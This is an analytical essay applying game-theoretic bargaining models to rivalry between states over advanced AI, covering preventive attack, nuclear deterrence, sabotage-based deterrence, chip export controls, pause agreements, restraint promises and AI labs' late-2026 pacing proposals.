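| Training runs on existing hardware | The programme is known, its progress mostly hidden | Bas and Coe's model of a known programme |
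| Better algorithms | Cheap and hidden, working and earning almost at once | Meirowitz and Sartori's secret arms |
| AI research that AI itself speeds up | Persistent, and costlier to stop each year | Krainin's long rise |
| AI's effect on the whole economy | Gradual, with no single decision behind it | Powell's and Krainin's models of a given rise |

Whether AI progress is a choice or a given depends as much on the time span as on the input. Over the next few months it is close to a given, because firms already own the chips, are training the next models and can improve their algorithms without buying anything. Over the next few years it is much more of a choice, because it depends on data centres that firms have not finished and that governments could permit, tax or forbid. Further ahead it may become a given again, if AI does most of the research and the business is too profitable to interrupt.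 A rival therefore has the best chance of influencing another state's AI by threat or treaty over the next few years, mainly through its compute.

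## What the models predict for rivalry over advanced AI

Applied to AI, the bargaining models differ on what would start a war, what agreement could prevent it, and what a state would be doing by showing restraint.

| Kind of model | What would cause a war over AI | Which bargain averts it | What restraint means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given rise | AI will soon add more to a rival's strength than the two states save by not fighting | None, if the rise is too large for today's concessions to offset | Investing while promising not to exploit the result |
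| Negotiable power | AI strength arrives in a jump, or a state cannot give it up without also giving up wealth | Limits on AI capability in return for other concessions | Not investing, or investing more slowly, under an agreement |
| Visible investment | The project pays for itself before a strike, or a strike has only a middling chance of success | Usually none is needed, because the threat of attack deters the investment | Not investing, for fear of attack |
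| Hidden investment | A rival suspects a project that it cannot see, or cannot tell how far a known one has got | A payment for not investing, with inspections that the rival trusts | Not investing, and letting the rival check |
| Responses short of war | The investor misjudges what its rival will tolerate, or the rival's pressure holds back its whole economy | A tacit one, in which limited pressure keeps the rise small enough to live with | Investing more slowly, to stay below what the rival will tolerate |

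### Who would attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply the theory of preventive war to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. They work through three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

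The RAND Corporation later published a version of the paper, which Clark (2025) quotes in issue 430 of the newsletter *Import AI*. This version lists four variables: the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of an attack, its cost, and how inevitable leaders think a conflict with the rival is. In the models, the shift is E, effectiveness is the chance that an attack succeeds or how long it delays the programme, and the cost is C. Most of the models have no term for the fourth variable, because they assume that a stronger rival will always demand more. A leader who sees an even chance of such demands should count only half of E.

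In Debs and Monteiro's terms, a state with a monopoly on AGI might be readier to attack than its rival because war would then destroy a smaller share of the disputed good, C. Suppose a war today would destroy a fifth of the good (C = 0.2) and the leading state has a 70% chance of winning it. With a monopoly on AGI, the leader would be certain to win and the war would destroy only a twentieth (C = 0.05). The lagging state has to attack before the monopoly exists, when C is still high, while the monopolist can attack after C has fallen.

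The monopoly would raise the leader's war payoff from 0.56 to 0.95, so E is 0.35 at a discount factor of 0.9. If the laggard later caught up, its war payoff would go from 0 back to 0.24, so E is 0.22. An attacker that is unsure whether its rival's project will succeed attacks only if it thinks the probability of success is at least C/E. This threshold is 57% for the laggard but only 23% for the monopolist. The monopolist has less to lose from the laggard catching up, but its threshold is lower because it would lose much less by fighting.

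This prediction depends on the assumption that AGI would let a state fight a war with few losses, even against a nuclear-armed rival. That is the most important assumption for the United States and China, since both have nuclear weapons.

### Whether AI would cancel nuclear deterrence

Fearon examined that assumption in a 2025 chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. AI would change this only if it let a state destroy all of its rival's nuclear forces in a first strike or defend against them almost perfectly. Fearon thinks both are unlikely.

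A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at the same time. It would involve thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could make the task harder by using decoys or by choosing its moves with coin flips, which no intelligence could predict from the information available to it. Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver nuclear weapons. Smugglers already get large amounts of drugs across borders, and Fearon asks why a state could not move small nuclear devices the same way.

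Economic growth would not help much either. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

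In the models, this changes the destructiveness of the war that the rising state could threaten later. In Powell's example, the stream of benefits is worth 20 and the rising state has a 30% chance of winning today. Suppose that war today also destroys nine tenths of everything. Fighting now is then worth 0.7 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.4 to the declining state. If AI will let its rival win with certainty and without damage, the declining state will have nothing left to bargain with. Peace is then worth at most 1, the value of the whole good for one period, so the declining state fights now despite the destruction.

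If nuclear retaliation survives, a later war would also destroy nine tenths of the value at stake. Even a rival sure of victory could get only 2 by fighting, which leaves up to 18 for the declining state, so peace could be worth as much as 1 + 0.95 × 18 = 18.1 to it. Whether AI removes the damage that the rising state would suffer in a war therefore matters much more than how AI changes the odds of victory.

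The figure of 18.1 assumes that the declining state keeps what both sides save by not fighting. If the rising state could dictate terms, it would offer almost nothing and the danger would return. Fearon's comparison with an auction is a reason to doubt that the rising state could do this, since a state that fears for its survival will accept more risk than one that wants a better deal.

Fearon accepts that AI could matter a good deal in smaller conflicts. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He is more worried that AI will help individuals and small groups build biological or chemical weapons. The great powers would share this danger and might cooperate to reduce it.

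### How sure a leader would have to be

Mueller's emphasis on leaders' beliefs implies that a leader who thinks a rival is close to being able to launch a disarming strike may attack even if such a strike is impossible. In the models, Fearon's argument is about the true size of E, while Mueller's is about the probability the attacker assigns to it.

The required probability depends on the expected damage. Suppose the declining state thinks that AI might give its rival a certain and costless victory, and that otherwise nuclear retaliation will remain possible. If a war today would destroy nine tenths of everything, the declining state should attack only if it is about 98% sure that AI will give its rival such a victory. If war would destroy half, 37% is enough.

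Estimates of the chance that a country alone with superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage vary widely. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* puts it above 50%, while a reader who had investigated the question replied that it was below 10%. Neither figure comes near 98%, which fits Burdette and Demelash's finding that war is unlikely. But the higher one is well above 37%, so a leader who expected to keep the fighting limited might still choose war. Burdette and Demelash's RAND version similarly concludes that leaders who think they can stop a hostile rival's AI by force without a general war "might roll the iron dice".

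A little evidence suggests that beliefs of this kind affect what officials recommend. RAND ran exercises in which participants advised the American government on its response to the arrival of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. But people in an exercise risk nothing by recommending force, and those who expected a first-mover advantage may have differed from the rest in other ways.

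Rendall and colleagues think that, for now, policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely. That could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. States might then accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Unjustified fears of a first strike could also make states quicker to shoot in a crisis that began over something else.

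If beliefs matter this much, how long leaders remain uncertain matters too. Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when states cannot tell how far their rivals have progressed, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor, replies that speed is itself the danger because competitors cut corners on safety and security.

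Both concerns have a basis in the models. In the game with hidden investment, a long period of doubt gives a suspicious state more chances to attack by mistake. A short race compresses the same shift into fewer periods, which makes war more likely when the rise is exogenous. Kreps's proposal requires the race to be open as well as fast, but METR's redacted report on Anthropic suggests that firms in a race have strong reasons to keep their progress secret.

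### Sabotage as a deterrent

A state that won't risk a war may still be willing to sabotage its rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence based on this, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If any state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and the paper describes such sabotage as relatively easy.

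*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), breaks the argument about artificial superintelligence (ASI) into three claims: China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops ASI, it will therefore resort to sabotage, and the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

This is essentially Debs and Monteiro's game with visible investment. China's fear corresponds to a large E, its willingness to act means that E exceeds the cost of acting, and the United States backs down as the target does when it chooses not to invest. In that game, a believable threat keeps the target from investing only if the attack would probably succeed and the project has not already produced gains that cover the investment.

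Sabotage costs less than war, so the threat is easier to believe, but that does not make it a better deterrent. Suppose sabotage costs the deterrer 0.05, a quarter of what war costs in the example, and costs the target nothing beyond its programme. With E at 0.45 and an investment that costs 0.1, sabotage is worth trying if its chance of success is above 11%, but it deters the target only if that chance is at least 78%. Between those values, the target invests and the deterrer sabotages its programme. The equivalent range for war was narrower, from 44% to 78%, so the likely result of using sabotage instead is repeated attacks on projects that continue regardless.

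*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, doubts that a threat to attack would be believable. It argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It also argues that neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

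Each objection corresponds to a condition in the models. Hundreds of targets lower the chance of success, and poor intelligence lowers signal quality. Without a threshold, a state can advance in steps that are each too small to fight over, as Fearon's proposer does with territory. The objections are strongest against physical attacks on a whole industry. A campaign against one very large training project would have fewer targets, although delaying a few projects might not change the balance of power for long.

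Mueller points out that the victim of a cyberattack or covert sabotage might not be able to identify the attacker, which makes it hard to deter such attacks by threatening retaliation. Secrecy also weakens MAIM. Covert sabotage carries less risk of retaliation, but a laboratory that blames a failed training run on its own engineers will try again.

Other RAND authors want to make sabotage harder. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) recommends making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it. The paper on preventive attack similarly recommends building dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, in advice that Clark quotes.

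MAIM works only if AI projects are vulnerable, so it conflicts with a strategy of resilience. In the example, a state that hardened its data centres enough to cut the chance of a successful military strike from 80% to 60% would have made matters worse, because it would no longer be afraid to invest but its rival would still find an attack worthwhile. The rival would give up on a strike only if its chance of success fell below 44%. For sabotage costing 0.05, the threshold is 11%, which would be very hard to reach. A government that relies on resilience should therefore probably finish most of the protection before starting the investment that would alarm its rival.

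### Export controls as a barrier

Export controls on advanced chips avoid some of these problems. A government can impose them openly, keep them for years and lift them in return for concessions. In Liu and Wen's model, the rising state keeps up a trade barrier to make itself a less valuable prize. With chip controls, the state that fears being overtaken sets up the barrier to make its rival's investment more expensive.

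In Debs and Monteiro's game, controls that raise the cost of investing make up for poor intelligence. With E at 0.45, raising that cost from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the share of secret programmes that the deterrer has to detect from 78% to 56%. If the cost rose above 0.45, the target would not invest even without a threat.

However, the controls work only on hardware. A state that cannot buy chips has more reason to look for better algorithms, which are hard for a rival to detect. The controls may therefore slow the investment but also lower signal quality, and poorer signals make a war fought on suspicion more likely.

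A barrier also does more damage as AI spreads through an economy. Chips are not yet as important to China as American oil was to Japan in 1941, and China can make some of its own chips. But if most industries came to depend on AI, chip controls would hold back the whole economy, and Monteiro and Debs expect even a weaker state to fight in that situation.

Taiwan makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to increase the chance that a crisis over the island ends in war. Export controls could add to the danger if the Chinese government decided that Taiwan's factories were giving its rival a lead it could not close.

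### Whether rivals would agree to pause

If threats and barriers are unreliable, the two states might agree to stop, though sceptics argue that each would then have reason to cheat. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask whether a pause could be in each state's own interest.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing, and then one of them develops superintelligence. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth less; the difference is the winner's advantage. A state that pauses takes every precaution, so its victories are always safe. A state that races is more likely to win, but 15% of its victories end in a loss of control that harms both states. The 15% is based on surveys of AI researchers. *L* is the cost of losing control, measured against the value of winning.

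Suppose the states are equally capable and the loser gets nothing. If both pause, each has an even chance and expects 0.5. With the model's figures, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time and expects

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*L*).

This is less than 0.5 if *L* is above about 1.6. A state will therefore pause if it thinks losing control is more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good and it expects its rival to pause too. If it expects its rival to race, it will pause only if *L* is above 8.9. Between these values, it is stable for both states to pause or for both to race, so the result depends on whether they trust each other to pause.

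| Case, with two equally capable states | *L* at which a state pauses if its rival does | *L* at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The winner takes everything and capability largely decides who wins | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The winner takes everything and the outcome is less predictable | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The loser still gets 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |

A smaller prize for the winner and more uncertainty about the technology make a pause easier to sustain, while a large gap between the states can make it harder. If one state would win 90% of the time when both pause, for any *L* between about 1 and 3.7 the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake the leader.

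In this model, if two states both pause, one of them still wins and collects the prize safely. Pausing therefore means investing in superintelligence more slowly, and the model does not cover a lasting ban, under which nobody would win.

Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing. They cite a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures, opinion polls, and the safety institutes that several governments set up. These are good evidence of public concern but weak evidence that any government would value avoiding the risk more than 1.6 times as much as winning.

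Tan (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In the model, two states decide when to deploy AGI. Suppose deployment costs 1, AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each state 20. If AGI is safe, the first state to deploy it gets its whole value of 4. That state's expected payoff is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 20 − 1 = −1.8, while a state that lets its rival go first expects −0.2 × 20 = −4. Each state would therefore rather deploy first than let its rival do so, although both would be better off if neither deployed.

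A state's expected loss from catastrophe is 4 whichever side deploys, so it doesn't affect the state's decision. A state will deploy if AGI is worth more than 1.25, but deployment is profitable only if AGI is worth more than 6.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If a catastrophe meant a loss of 100 for each state, the top of the range would rise to 26.25, but states would still deploy at any value above 1.25.

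The incentive to deploy first is stronger if each state thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's. A state that gives its own AGI an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's 70% gains 2 in expected safety by going first. That gain exceeds the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy even an AGI that had no other value to it. In this version of the model, a state that fears catastrophe more has a stronger reason to deploy first.

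Tan considers two remedies. A regulator could make developers post a large deposit, which they would forfeit if they deployed AGI without a safety certificate. Or a treaty could give the loser part of the prize. In the example, giving the loser 44% would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for both states together.

The bargaining models give reasons to doubt both remedies when the competitors are states. No regulator has authority over both the United States and China. A state that has won the race also has little reason to hand over 44% of the prize. This is the same commitment problem that stops a rising state from credibly promising good terms to a declining one. Prize-sharing looks more practical between firms in one country, where a court can enforce the contract.

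The two models differ mainly in what they assume about the rival. Tan assumes that if one state waits, the other deploys at the same risk, while Roussel and colleagues assume that the rival may also pause and that a careful winner removes the danger. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that shared risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. Tan describes a race that is already under way, which makes it more plausible that the rival would deploy, though governments that could see each other waiting would have reason to reconsider that assumption.

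Neither Roussel and colleagues nor Tan model attacks on a rival's project. If attacks were possible in Tan's example, a state that could stop its rival at a loss of less than 1.8 would do better by attacking than by deploying first. If the size of the catastrophe rose from 20 to 100, a state would accept a loss of up to 17.8 for a successful attack. Shared risk does not change the decision to race in Tan's model, but the option to attack would make it a reason for war, even if the attacker did not think its rival meant any harm.

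A more modest bargain would let the race continue but separate military from commercial AI. Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would enforce common standards, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks, to make military AI recognisable. Firms might join to keep access to profitable markets. Such a cartel could help a state keep a profitable AI industry without alarming its rival, by letting it show that the industry is not also a weapons programme. It would do less about a general-purpose model that an army could start using overnight.

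### Promising not to exploit an advantage

A state might also continue developing AI and try to convince others that it won't use it against them. Patell and Guest call this restraint. They propose that the United States commit not to threaten its adversaries' survival, even if it gains AI that would make doing so easy. They compare this to American decisions during the Cold War to design nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war.

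One of the two problems they identify, which they call the "power shift" problem, is that a promise has to hold in a future where the United States is far stronger. The gain from breaking it will be much larger then, and penalties that seem large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made enormously rich.

In Powell's example, the rising state offers to accept 0.4 of the good in every period, worth 8, although after its rise it could get 9.6 by fighting. A penalty of more than 1.6 for breaking its word would make the offer believable. If AI let the same state take everything without damage, the state would gain 12 by breaking its word, so the penalty would have to be more than seven times as large.

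Damage to a government's reputation, the usual penalty for breaking a promise, would probably be too weak a deterrent. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited. Other governments normally punish broken promises in later dealings, but they could do little to a state with a decisive advantage.

The other difficulty, the "type shift" problem, is that intentions change. One administration's sincere promise may not bind the next, and leaders may become more aggressive as dominance gets closer. If each new administration had a one in ten chance of wanting to exploit the advantage, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of five would want to. Most models of signalling assume that a state's aims stay the same, so they overstate how much a sincere gesture today can prove.

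Patell and Guest's strongest remedy is a "foreclosure guarantee," an action that makes it very difficult or impossible to use the advantage later, like scrapping a battleship in Chadefaux's model. Their weaker options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave. But a government that controlled a model could presumably rewrite its specification, so the promise would reassure a rival only to the extent that the rival could check which version was running.

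Less reassurance may be enough if the adversary is uncertain. Patell and Guest point out that the adversary may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that the United States would use it. Suppose it gives each of these an 80% probability. The chance that all three hold is then 51%, above the 37% that justified an attack when war would destroy half of everything. If American promises cut only the probability of use to 50%, the combined chance falls to 32%, and the adversary would do better to wait. An adversary already sure of the first two would need much more reassurance.

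This approach does not address accidents. In Tan's model, the catastrophe harms the rival even if the state that deployed the AI had good intentions toward that rival. A promise not to exploit AI would not reassure a government that mainly feared losing control of AI. Such a government would want its rival to invest less or more slowly.

### Slowing the investment

Two AI companies proposed restraint of that kind on 30 November 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, while smaller-scale research continued. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a model. On the same day, according to The Next Web, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed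 human ability, and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were adequate.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In the models, such a short postponement makes almost no difference to a rival. If a period is a year and the discount factor is 0.9, a three-day postponement lowers E by less than 0.1 per cent.

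Even a full year's delay would lower E by only 10%, since a shift that comes later is still the same size. Krainin similarly finds that a slow rise can cause a war if it goes on long enough. A slower pace helps more if the rival uses the time to catch up or negotiate, or if the developer uses it to make the AI safer. Anthropic said its delay was for safety, so the delay is better judged by what the company does with the six weeks than by the effect on the balance of power.

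OpenAI's proposal is closer to Chadefaux's bargaining over power, because it would cap capability itself. But the parties would be firms, and a cap would reassure the Chinese government only if it could verify that American laboratories were complying. If only American laboratories took part, China would have less to fear from them and a better chance of overtaking them. The United States would have to decide whether it could tolerate that risk.

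The limits would also rise as safeguards improved. Raising them makes sense if the danger is an AI that escapes control, but it does not solve the commitment problem, because a rival that fears American power would not be reassured if the United States had its most capable AI firmly under control.
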